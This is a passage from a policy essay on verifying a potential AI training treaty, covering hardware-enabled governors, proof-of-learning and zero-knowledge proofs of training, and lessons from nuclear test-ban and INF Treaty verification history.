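Part of the forecast came true early, as a FlexHEG prototype was measuring a chip's power use at high resolution by April 2025. But Petrie and Aarne still listed the main components as future projects: the enclosure, a trustworthy secure processor, an accurate record of the chip's calculations, and software to check that record automatically. Integration and deployment would follow. It is unclear whether anyone combined the components into a complete FlexHEG by the end of the year. At least one company, TamperSec, was working on tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips and sent people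 to the Berkeley workshop.

The other parts of the Berkeley design had not advanced much further by mid-2026. Cankaya and colleagues had simulated their gateway in software at about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. They note that other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at 100 gigabits, so speed alone may not be a serious obstacle. Nobody had tested the gateway in hardware, though Cankaya and colleagues thought a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The engineering company Amodo Design had published a first test of wiping a machine's memory.

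This record is weak evidence of how fast a well-funded team could work, because the consolidated effort the memo called for does not seem to have happened. Cankaya's workshop report describes the field as tiny and short of people, money and coordination, with technical demonstrations still at an early stage. The community has since grown, or at least become more visible. On 17 May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) on checking claims about AI systems, although many of the uses they discussed were commercial.

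Scher and Thiergart's estimate of one to three years also assumes a serious effort. Few people have been doing the work in the two years since it was published, so the lead time has not shrunk by two years. A funder who plans to start in 2027 should add the time needed to find engineers who understand both fast networks and hardware security. If that takes a year, the total becomes two to four years. Recruiting these engineers is therefore a useful part of a head start, and it doesn't commit anyone to a particular device.

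The preferred design also changed while the hardware progressed slowly. The 2024 memo expressed the hope that FlexHEGs would remove the need for chip registries and human inspections. The 2026 design relies on both, and in return it avoids jointly trusted processors, which may be the hardest part to build. If manufacturers had made a million secure processors to the earlier plan, many might now be unsuitable. For the next year or two, it makes more sense to pay for small working systems, and for people to test their security by attacking them, than to order devices in bulk.

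## Proofs of training: when the missing piece is a discovery

The trusted cluster can show that an answer came from the declared model. Under a limit on training, the verifier also has to know how the developer trained that model. Researchers have tried two kinds of proof of training. The developer can save its work during training so that the verifier can repeat parts of it, or it can supply a mathematical proof that the verifier checks without seeing the model or the data. Repeating parts of the training already works for small models. A mathematical proof of a frontier training run would require an advance that hasn't been made, so nobody can say how many years away it is.

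### Repeating parts of a training run

A large model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly at each step, using a new batch of data. Anyone who has the weights from before a step, the batch and the developer's settings can redo the step and check whether the result matches the weights the developer reported.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a procedure:

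1. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records its settings and the data it used at each step.
2. It publishes a timestamped signature of these records, so that it cannot change them later.
3. The verifier picks some of the segments between one saved state and the next.
4. For each segment, the verifier starts from the earlier state, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the later state.

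Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over who owned a model, so they worried about thieves who would fake a training history using less computation than training takes. Their verifier rechecked the segments in which the weights had changed most, where they expected such a forgery to be easiest to spot. A government that breaks a treaty is a harder opponent because it has already done the training, knows the true history, and might do a second run if that would make the first look compliant.

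In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) adapted the idea to treaties. At random moments, each chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory. An inspector who found a hash could ask the developer for the training history that produced those weights. The developer would first hand over hashes of its records, and would open the records themselves only inside a trusted cluster.

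Shavit also worked out how many chips to inspect, a number that grows in proportion to the world's computing power and shrinks as the limit rises. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of about 10^25 operations, about 230 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, would have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that reached twice the limit. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. For the stock of chips projected earlier for the end of 2027, the same formula gives about 100 inspectors for a limit of 10^26, but about 10,000 for the limit of 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty. The formula assumes that every chip logs its own activity reliably, which many chips already sold cannot do.

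Finding a hash is useful only if the verifier can tell a true training history from a forged one. A developer could present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended and each below the limit. Shavit proposed requiring every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that nobody could pass off a half-trained model as a fresh start. But Shavit left the general problem of an efficient and provably secure check unsolved and warned that there might be "a long way to go".

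*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) solved parts of the problem. It derived both the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character of the data changes both, so a developer cannot easily work backwards from a finished model to an innocent-looking dataset.

They also found that a model does unusually well on data it has just seen. A verifier can therefore test whether each saved state does unusually well on the data that supposedly came just before it. When run on 1 per cent of the data, these tests take 1.3 per cent of the computation used in training, not counting any segments of training that the verifier repeats.

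Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and found the same memory effect in other models with up to a billion weights. The tests detected histories that joined two different runs, contained invented intermediate states or left out declared data. They could not detect extra, undeclared data, because the verifier did not know what to look for. Repeating the affected segment would reveal the extra data, but a developer who added a modest amount to only a few segments would probably escape detection.

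The defence based on data order also fails for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The developer cannot fix the data in advance because the model has not produced it yet. Training may shift towards material that models generate, which would make this gap more important. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that detecting data and code designed to fool this kind of partial repetition of training was still an open problem.

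### What 300 checks can catch

The arithmetic used earlier to sample a chip register also works for segments. If a fraction f of them is false and the verifier checks k at random, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^k

For f = 1 per cent and k = 300, this is again about 95 per cent. The formula does not include the total number of segments, so a longer run does not need more checks if the same share of it is false.

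The formula assumes that the developer has committed to every saved state before the verifier chooses which segments to check, and that the verifier chooses at random. It also assumes that the forgery is spread across enough segments. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have about a 3 per cent chance of finding it.

The most doubtful assumption is that the verifier recognises a false segment whenever it checks one. If it recognises one with probability d, f × d replaces f in the formula. With f still at 1 per cent, a verifier that recognises half of the false segments it checks has a 78 per cent chance of catching the cheat with 300 checks. It would need about 600 to get back to 95 per cent. If it recognises one in ten, the chance with 300 checks falls to 26 per cent. If the developer has a trick that works every time, d is zero and extra checks do not help.

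Checks on a frontier model would also be slow. If the declared run of 2 × 10^26 operations from the first section had 100,000 steps and produced a model with a trillion weights, saving the weights every ten steps would divide the run into 10,000 segments. Checking 300 of them would mean repeating 3 per cent of the run, which would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips almost six months. Saving the weights after every step would cut this to 17 days, because each segment would be a tenth as long, but the developer would have to store about 200 petabytes.

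To save storage, Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier pick a long segment and the developer redo it, saving more states along the way. The verifier then checks some of the shorter pieces between those states. But if only one of ten pieces is false and the verifier checks one, it detects the forgery a tenth of the time, which is the 26 per cent case above.

### When two chips disagree

The repeated result may not match the saved one even when nobody has cheated, because two chips can give different answers to the same sum. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of the additions matters. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and different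 models of chip combine the pieces in different orders. The resulting differences are tiny at first but grow over many training steps.

Jia and colleagues therefore accepted any result within a set distance of the saved state. This protects honest developers but gives dishonest ones room to hide changes. Other researchers later showed that they could forge training histories that passed the check.

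*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removed the tolerance. In its method, the developer calculates with extra digits and then rounds. Two chips usually round to the same number, but sometimes one gets 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, which round to 2 and 3. The developer therefore records which way it rounded in close cases, and the verifier rounds the same way. This reproduced training exactly across three types of Nvidia chip, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. The paper left distributed training for future work, and every frontier run has to be distributed over many chips.

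Progress since then has been quick:

- *Verde* (2025) introduced a library that makes different chips perform the operations in the same order.
- *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduced the matrix multiplications of Nvidia chips bit for bit on ordinary processors. This could suit a verifier that trusts only simple computers, although such checks would probably be slow.
- *OPEN-1B* (2026) provides a tool for auditing any step of a language model's main training run on common hardware, including Apple computers.
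- *CertiSum* (2026), from November, reports identical training on Nvidia and AMD chips, even when the work is divided among the chips differently. It was often faster than training in a common 16-bit format.

One frontier developer can also repeat training exactly, at least on its own systems. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model give the same result every time. An agreement between the United States and China would need results to match across different chips as well, because each country's verifiers might want to repeat the other's training on their own country's hardware, Nvidia's for the Americans and Huawei's for the Chinese.

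In 2023, Choi and colleagues called the noise from hardware "irreducible", and Shavit expected even two runs of the same training to diverge. Three years later, this looks mostly like an engineering problem. Demand for reproducible results came largely from developers, for whom unstable results are a nuisance. On one model with 7 billion weights, changing the number or type of chips and how many requests they handled together shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points. *CertiSum* lists training audits as one use of its method, alongside finding bugs and making reinforcement learning more consistent.

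Repeating the training exactly raises d for the segments a verifier checks, because any undeclared data changes the result. It doesn't help with segments that nobody checks, or with data designed to produce a forbidden model even when the developer trains on it exactly as declared. The second problem still needs new ideas for reinforcement learning.

### Proofs that reveal only the result

Repeating the work requires a trusted cluster, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A zero-knowledge proof would remove that requirement by letting the developer prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing anything else about the weights or the data.

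The developer first commits to the hidden numbers so that it cannot change them later. Software then turns the computation into a large set of equations that those numbers satisfy only if every operation was correct. Checking each equation would be slow, so the proof system combines them into polynomials. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so a test at a random point will almost certainly expose a false claim. The verifier can do its part of the check in less than a second.

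The advantages for a treaty are large. The proof can cover every step of the training, so a cheat cannot hope that a sample will miss the false part. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, since a faulty or sabotaged chip cannot produce a valid proof of a false result except by extraordinary luck. But the developer has to do far more calculation to produce the proof than to train the model.

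In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected the resource requirements of earlier systems and added those of their own. They ran the first system in the table on their own equipment and took the figures for the next three from the original papers.

| System | Model | Weights | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT (2023) | Simple statistical classifier | 1,000 | Training | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation |
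| Kaizen (2024) | Image classifier | 10.1 million | One training step | 15 minutes |
| ZKAudit (2024) | Image classifier | 3.5 million | One training step | 5.5 minutes |
| Confidential-DPproof (2024) | Simple statistical classifier | 41,000 | Training with a privacy guarantee | 100 hours |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | One test of a finished model | 41 to 59 seconds |

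Proving times depend on the equipment and on what each team counted. Srivastava and colleagues, for instance, reported 22 minutes for a Kaizen step, compared with 6 seconds for training and checking the same step by their own method of repetition.

This is far from what a frontier run would need, even by a rough estimate. A model with a trillion weights is about 100,000 times as large as Kaizen's. If proving time grew only in proportion to size, one step would take 2.8 years on the same equipment, and 100,000 steps would take 280,000 years. Spreading the work over 100,000 such machines would cut the total to 2.8 years. The true gap is much larger, because Kaizen's step used only 16 images, while even the small GPT-2 in the experiments by Choi and colleagues processed nearly half a million tokens at each step.

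Liang and colleagues avoided the problem by proving a finished model's test performance instead of its training. The developer commits to the model, the verifier then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the model did on them. Because the length of the training no longer matters, they could handle models more than a hundred times the size of Kaizen's. The proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, but that figure is the sum of separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data, for a test of 512 tokens, so a complete system may well be slower.

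Committing to the weights took roughly 130 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, a trillion weights would take about a day and a half on a single chip from 2020, which is feasible for a developer. But the proof covers a version of the model with rounded weights, and it doesn't show how the developer trained the model. It could support a rule that a model must pass a safety test, but not a limit of 10^26 training operations, because a model trained with more than that may still score badly on a test.

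### Planning for an unknown date

A planner can list the stages of building a retrofit device, give each a best and a worst case, and revise the total as the work goes on. The same is possible for exact repetition on more types of chip, because engineers know what a solution would look like. But nobody knows what the first stage would be for a proof of an entire frontier run that needs little computation. Reducing the computation a millionfold takes twenty doublings in efficiency, or twenty years at one a year, though a single good idea might provide most of the reduction much sooner. In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, the largest model with a proved training step still dates from 2024.

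One can treat the missing advance as having a certain chance of arriving each year. The table shows what different chances would mean. These chances are illustrative, because there is no record from which to estimate the true figure, which could be zero.

| Chance of the advance each year | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% |

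Engineers would then need more time to build the result, test it against attacks and install it. If that work took two years, the total would still be unknown because the wait for the discovery is unknown, so a figure such as "five years" for cryptographic proofs of training would be little more than a guess.

This uncertainty is a reason to start early. Governments that wait for a crisis lose years in which somebody might have had the idea. If the chance of a discovery is 10 per cent a year, five years of early research gives a 41 per cent chance that the advance already exists when they decide. More money helps up to a point, because two independent teams with a 10 per cent chance each have a 19 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The experiments are also cheap. Choi and colleagues used four chips, and Liang and colleagues took their measurements on one.

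Researchers also need time to find the flaws in a proposed method. They published ways to forge proof-of-learning within about a year, and Choi and colleagues proposed new tests the year after, while naming further attacks that those tests would miss. Each round helped researchers understand the method better, and a treaty would be safer with a check that outsiders had spent ten years trying to fool.

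The same uncertainty is a reason to rely on other tools. Negotiators can't set a starting date for a treaty that depends on a discovery nobody has made, but they can plan around chip registers, gateways and inspectors. Even a perfect proof would cover only the training that a developer declares, so the verifier would still need those tools to look for undeclared training. Companies already pay for much of the work on exact repetition. AI should also speed up mathematics more than physical work, so a funder could reasonably leave the search for more efficient proofs until later and spend the money on hardware trials.

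No agreement should wait for a zero-knowledge proof of frontier training, but a few small grants to look for one make sense because success would remove the need for a trusted cluster. Research on checking training by repeating it deserves more money now, above all for attempts to forge training histories and for methods that cover reinforcement learning.

Developers could also begin keeping the records without a treaty. Shavit proposed that companies voluntarily publish hashes of their training histories, which reveals no secrets. Verifiers cannot repeat a run if nobody saved its intermediate states, and a hash published years later doesn't show that the records are original. A company that starts in 2027 could one day prove how it trained its models from that year on, but probably not how it trained the earlier ones.

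## What the nuclear test ban shows about research before agreement

The lead times for AI verification tools are forecasts, because nobody has finished building the tools. By contrast, governments have discussed a nuclear test ban since the 1950s, and scientists have worked on ways to verify one for almost as long, so we can check which came first and whether the research shortened the talks.

Most of the difficulty in verifying a test ban came from underground tests. An explosion in the air produces a flash and fallout that other countries can detect from far away. An underground explosion mostly shakes the ground, as an earthquake does. The argument over verification was therefore largely about seismology, the study of waves that travel through the earth.

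### Project Vela began during the talks

In 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a complete ban on nuclear tests. *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification* (Baker, Hart and Doherty, 1983), a study for the American Defense Nuclear Agency, reports that the experts' plan needed 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships. With about 30 people at each station, the land network alone would have employed around 5,000. The staff would also have inspected the sites of suspicious tremors.

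A parallel conference on preventing surprise attacks made no progress. The Americans sent technical experts and the Soviets sent political representatives, so the two sides had little to say to each other.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened treaty talks on 31 October 1958. *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions* explained a little over two years later that American policy was to sign only if an effective control system would police the ban. By early 1959, American officials doubted that the network designed in Geneva could do what the experts had promised. The State Department asked for a panel of scientists to look for improvements, and the panel called for basic research in seismology.

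That research became Project Vela. The Defense Department started it on 2 September 1959 in response to the panel, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). It aimed to detect smaller explosions, tell them apart from earthquakes, and develop methods for inspecting suspicious sites. In May 1960 the president announced a major expansion of the underground part "to support these negotiations" (Bates, *Vela Uniform*, 1961). Spending rose from $10 million in one fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million in the next, which made it the largest ground-based science project in the United States. The programme aimed for a marked improvement within two years.

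Vela began about ten months after the talks began and nearly four years before the first test-ban treaty. It is therefore a precedent for research before a treaty, but a poor one for research before governments want a treaty, because the American government was already negotiating one and had found that it could not verify compliance.

Later accounts can blur the order of events. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), the laboratory's president wrote that Sandia had developed satellite detectors in the late 1950s to support the treaty against atmospheric tests, which governments signed only in 1963. An article in the same issue says that design of the instruments for the Vela satellites began in the 1960s. A quick reader of the president's account could conclude that the detectors were ready before diplomats agreed on the treaty.

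A negotiating demand is a request from governments in talks, or preparing for them, for a tool that checks a stated provision. Such a demand can increase funding quickly, as it did for Vela, whose budget grew more than sixfold in a year. This supports the earlier point that a year of work before the decision may accomplish less than a year after it. But even with that budget, Vela's managers expected to need two years, because they had to build stations and set off experimental explosions before they had data to analyse.

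### Three inspections or seven

Seismometers could not identify every tremor, so the United States wanted the right to send inspectors to some of the ambiguous ones. Baker, Hart and Doherty describe both sides' positions on inspections.

| Position | Inspections a year | Seismic stations on Soviet territory |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1961 | Up to 20 | About 19, with staff |
| United States, January 1963 | 7 | 7, without staff |
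| Soviet Union, January 1963 | At most 3 | 3, without staff |

A simple example shows what research could contribute. Suppose that the instruments record 100 ambiguous tremors in a year and that one of them is a secret test. Three inspections at randomly chosen sites have a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and seven have a 7 per cent chance. If better seismology lets analysts dismiss 80 of the tremors as earthquakes, three inspections have a 15 per cent chance. In this example, improving the instruments helps more than winning the argument about the number of visits. (Real inspectors would go to the most suspicious sites first, so their chances would be better than these.)

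Better seismology may therefore explain part of the American retreat from 20 inspections to seven. Twenty inspections among 100 tremors give the same chance of inspecting any given tremor as seven among 35. Politics probably explains a good deal too. According to an article in War on the Rocks, neither three nor seven came from a technical expert, and each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Baker, Hart and Doherty describe the American approach as technically grounded, but they also cite an account by Glenn Seaborg, then chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that Washington would have settled for six.

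The Soviet Union said that each country's own instruments were enough. It objected that inspections gave foreigners a chance to spy, and that asking for one amounted to an official accusation of cheating. Even if the two sides had compromised on the number of inspections, they would still have had to agree on how inspectors would work, who they would be and how large an area they could search. Baker, Hart and Doherty consider these disputes more important than the gap between three and seven inspections.

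Kennedy and Khrushchev gave up on a complete ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could monitor the other from outside its borders. It left underground tests legal.

Starting Vela earlier, say in 1955, would have improved the chances of a complete ban somewhat, though there is little reason to think it would have been enough. The United States might have reduced the number of inspections it requested sooner, and fewer inspections would have exposed fewer Soviet secrets. But better seismometers would not have settled how inspectors should behave, and the Soviet government disliked having them in the country at all.

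AI verification raises a similar fear of spying. *War on the Rocks* warns that better analysis helps a verifier detect a forbidden training run, but also helps it infer other things from the same records, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing capacity is. The inspected party could therefore be less willing to accept a more powerful tool. The article proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected party can confirm what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed, but says that whether this is feasible against a hostile state is conjecture. Research aimed only at better detection might therefore help an agreement less than its sponsors hope.

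Governments also sometimes ask for verification because they expect a refusal. In the first strategic arms talks, around 1970, the Nixon administration proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, but only with on-site inspection. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, which would also have favoured the United States in other ways. Baker, Hart and Doherty conclude that the inspection condition let the White House calm its domestic critics with no real risk of having to carry out the ban. A government that blames the lack of an agreement on missing verification tools may not have wanted an agreement.

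### Working while the talks stopped and started

In 1974, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The United States did not ratify it until December 1990. Before that, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. They laid a cable near the device and recorded how quickly the blast crushed it, which gave a good estimate of the explosion's size if they knew the properties of the local rock. According to The Moscow Times (2018), the results led to extra verification measures that allowed the United States to ratify the treaty.

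In this case, the lack of a verification method does seem to have delayed a treaty, although American doubts about Soviet honesty also contributed. Starting research earlier could have shortened the delay only to a limited extent, because the decisive step was a visit to the other side's test site, which no laboratory could arrange without an invitation.

Between 1977 and 1980 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union again negotiated a complete ban. They made major progress on inspections, which they had failed to agree on in 1963. One side would present evidence for an inspection, and the other could refuse only with a satisfactory explanation. An unresolved refusal would go to the UN Security Council. They also made progress on placing monitoring stations on each other's territory. Sandia's engineers built an unattended seismic station for this purpose in less than 18 months.

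These talks failed for political reasons, even though verification was in better shape than it had ever been. The American debate was mostly about whether old warheads would stay reliable without tests and what a ban would do to the weapons laboratories. Relations with Moscow were also getting worse, and the Senate never voted on SALT II, another major arms treaty. This episode is the clearest evidence in this history against the idea that better verification tools bring about agreements.

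The best precedent for early research on verifying an AI treaty began just before those talks. In March 1976 Sweden submitted two papers on monitoring a test ban to the disarmament conference in Geneva, and on 22 July the conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts, according to Console in *The GSE Story*. The group's job was to consider how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events. There was no treaty text yet, so the group was not designing a provision for one.

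After 1980 there were no negotiations on a complete ban for more than 13 years, but the group kept meeting. It held its first technical trial in 1984, and there was still no treaty when it met for its 32nd session in the summer of 1991, under the Swedish seismologist Ola Dahlman (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). American funding did not rise and fall with the negotiations either. The seismic research budget of the Pentagon's research agency was lowest in 1979, at $8 million, while the talks were still going on, and reached $18 million in 1982, after they had collapsed. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation, and the agency had other reasons to fund the research, since the United States wanted to know about foreign nuclear tests whether or not a treaty banned them.

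The treaty talks opened in January 1994 under a mandate to take the group's work into account. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) says 156 states had supported that mandate. By March the group was reporting directly to the negotiating committee. Its third trial began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995, and 60 countries took part. Eighteen months of results were used in recommendations for turning the trial into the treaty's permanent monitoring system. A computer centre that the Pentagon had paid for in the 1980s became the prototype of the treaty's data centre. Governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996.

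The group improved the treaty's monitoring. Ringdal (1996) wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four planned technologies, largely because of the group's work. The other three detect radioactive material, sound waves in the oceans and low-frequency sound in the air.

It is much less clear that the group shortened the talks. Negotiators put all four technologies into the treaty, three of them less developed, so they did not insist on twenty years of trials before signing. The talks lasted about two years and eight months. Their first chairman, Miguel Marín Bosch, tried to finish before a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1995, but missed that target by more than a year despite the seismologists' head start. The group probably saved more time after signature, because the new organisation could take over a working seismic network instead of having to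 design one.

In the earlier model, extending a head start saves no more time once it exceeds the lead time minus the delay the parties can tolerate. The group had about 17 and a half years before the 1994 talks, more than twice the time it needed to reach its first trial, so by this model many of its years were wasted. But nobody in 1976 could have known that waiting until 1986 would be safe, and if the talks of 1977 to 1980 had succeeded, the group would have started too late.

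VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, has proposed a similar group for nuclear disarmament (VERTIC, 2019). Participants at a meeting described by Wilton Park (2019) drew the lesson that technical work is worth continuing even when political progress is blocked. Dahlman later quoted the Royal Society's hope that scientific cooperation could "catalyze" the political conditions for disarmament. The history of the test ban group offers weak support for that hope, since its members had been cooperating for 15 years before the Cold War ended and the talks became possible.

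The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* (2009) attributed the delay to political and institutional obstacles. As of June 2026, the commission in Vienna was still preparing the monitoring system for the day "when the Treaty enters into force" (CTBTO Youth Group, 2026). The stations have been running provisionally and have detected tests, so the research has been useful, but the binding agreement it was meant for has not yet taken effect.

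### The missile treaty and the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, or INF Treaty, looks like a better case for early research. It abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and it did enter into force. Harack and colleagues credit new verification methods with helping to make the treaty possible, citing Toivanen's case study *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, written at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Toivanen argues that the methods existed before anyone raised the subject in the negotiations, and that they had an important effect, but "only after a period of latency", when political changes made them usable.

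The treaty's most ambitious measure stationed inspectors permanently at a missile factory in each country. During the talks, Soviet negotiators had declared that their factory at Votkinsk would keep making the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked like the banned SS-20, so inspectors had to check what left the factory. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty Americans lived beside the factory for thirteen years.

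Parts of this were old. The United States had been proposing inspections on Soviet territory since the 1940s, and Sandia had developed cameras, seals and tamper detection for civilian nuclear sites after 1970. In 1983 Baker, Hart and Doherty studied how inspectors could help verify limits on intermediate-range missiles, and reported that the US government was considering inspections at assembly plants. But they were studying a treaty that the United States had already drafted and was trying to negotiate.

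The equipment for the gate came later. In 1986 the Defense Department sent Sandia an "urgent request" for a full-scale demonstration, and engineers in Albuquerque were able to build one in three months because the parts were ordinary. Infrared beams like those on lift doors measured each vehicle, and a road scale like those used by highway departments weighed it. A lorry too small or too light to carry a nine-metre rocket motor could leave without stopping, and inspectors would examine the rest.

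This case only partly fits Toivanen's claim. The general methods existed before the negotiators needed them, and diplomats may not yet have discussed factory gates when the Pentagon called Sandia. But officials wanted the demonstration itself for a treaty under discussion. The case is better evidence for keeping skilled engineers employed than for building a particular device years in advance.

The two governments also signed the INF Treaty before its monitoring system was finished. Preparations for monitoring the factories "began in earnest" only after the signing in December 1987, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The treaty took effect in June 1988, and inspectors carried out more than 200 inspections that year while diplomats were still negotiating the procedures. An X-ray machine to look inside the Soviet missile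 containers became operational in March 1990, about 21 months after the treaty took effect. Both governments wanted the agreement, and they relied on human inspectors until the equipment was ready. The whole system took more than three years from the 1986 request to the X-ray machine, about as long as the slow estimate for an AI retrofit device.

The main change by 1987 was that the Soviet Union, under Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted American inspection schemes after rejecting them for decades. Having methods ready probably helped the two sides agree on a detailed text quickly, and may have helped with ratification. In January 1988 a Los Angeles Times opinion column, *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, complained that inspection was in the treaty "for political reasons", because years of accusations had persuaded Americans that nothing else would stop Soviet cheating. If the column was right, the inspectors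 were valuable partly because senators and voters wanted them, and so they helped to secure a treaty even if satellites could have done much of the checking.

### What a handful of treaties can support

People who want lessons for AI usually study treaties that governments have agreed to. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, examined five existing arrangements and concluded that effective verification will probably be a necessary foundation for any AI agreement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database of 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 to study what inspections an AI treaty would need. Agreed treaties are the right evidence for that question.

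Successful treaties alone can't show whether early research makes a treaty more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that governments considered 30 agreements and signed ten, and that researchers had started early on eight of those ten. If researchers had also started early on 16 of the 20 that failed, the success rate would be one third both with early research (8 of 24) and without it (2 of 6). If they had started early on only four of the failures, the success rates would be 67 per cent with early research (8 of 12) and 11 per cent without it (2 of 18). The successful cases are identical in both scenarios, so telling the two apart requires counting the failures, including verification work that no treaty used, such as the American field trials of inspection methods in the 1960s.

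Even a complete count could mislead, because governments pay for research when they think an agreement is likely, as they did with Vela's expansion and Sandia's demonstration. A strong correlation between research and treaties might then mean only that officials are good at predicting which talks will succeed.

The cases are more useful for testing general claims, since one counterexample is enough to disprove them. The INF Treaty took effect without its X-ray machine, so governments do not always need finished tools before they sign. The talks of 1977 to 1980 made progress on inspections but still failed, so good tools do not guarantee an agreement. The Group of Scientific Experts survived a long gap between negotiations, so research can outlast such a gap. The cases do not show how many months a funder would save by starting AI research early.

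The Group of Scientific Experts also had an advantage that AI researchers lack. Seismic waves travelled through rock in 1996 as they had in 1976, so a method that worked in an early trial was still sound when the treaty talks opened. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, and they expect inspection rules to need continuous revision. After a 17-year head start, methods for monitoring a particular generation of chips would be of little use, but the researchers would still know how to build and attack monitors.

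## The objection that research stalls when no negotiator wants it

Someone can accept that verification tools take years to build and still doubt that researchers will get far before a government asks for them. A negotiating demand tells engineers what to build, and it usually brings money and permission too. Without one, the objection runs, each difficulty leads to the next:

1. Nobody with authority decides what the tool has to prove or how much error is acceptable.
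2. Funders see no specification and no buyer, so they give little.
3. Engineers with little money and no official backing cannot try their prototypes in real data centres.
4. Intelligence agencies do not spend their best people on attacking a prototype that nobody plans to use.
5. No government installs a tool that skilled attackers have not tried to break.

The Group of Scientific Experts kept working for more than 13 years without test-ban talks, which contradicts at least the first three steps of the objection, but its work did end up in a treaty. Two other projects produced verification work that no agreement ever used, so they are better cases for finding where the objection holds.

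### Measuring plutonium without revealing secrets

In the 1990s the United States and Russia had surplus weapons plutonium and wanted to show that it would not go back into warheads. According to the Acronym Institute, the two countries' ministers and the head of the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative in September 1996 to carry out commitments that Clinton and Yeltsin had made. So from the start, both governments wanted the project's results.

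The IAEA had to confirm that a sealed container really held weapons plutonium, but its inspectors could not look at the raw measurements, which would have revealed secrets about weapon design. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, recounts that the three parties first looked for an instrument incapable of picking up anything secret. They found none. They settled on sensitive instruments behind an "information barrier", which shows the inspector only the answers to three questions:

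- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is it weapons-grade, with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240?
- Does its mass exceed a minimum agreed for that site?

A green light means yes and a red light no, and the machine disables itself if anyone opens it.

The experts set many of their own requirements. They considered four levels of ambition and chose the second, under which the IAEA would accept secret items without trying to prove they came from warheads. They also assumed that a state could gain a strategic advantage by secretly taking back about 1 per cent of the monitored material. Nobody formally adopted that figure, but the group used it to work out how many containers inspectors should sample.

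By 2002 they had a technical method for plutonium (though not for uranium), a draft legal agreement, funding options and outline arrangements for a first storage site in each country. They said in their final report that they had found no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from doing the job. One unofficial estimate put the running cost at $10 million a year.

Neither government carried it out. Shea writes that the parties were close to settling the draft agreement in November 2001, but the new Bush and Putin administrations cared less about it than their predecessors. A separate plutonium deal in 2000 had also drawn political attention away. In 2002 the two governments declared the study a success and closed it. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that calling the project a feasibility study may have made it easier to fund, but also made it too easy to abandon.

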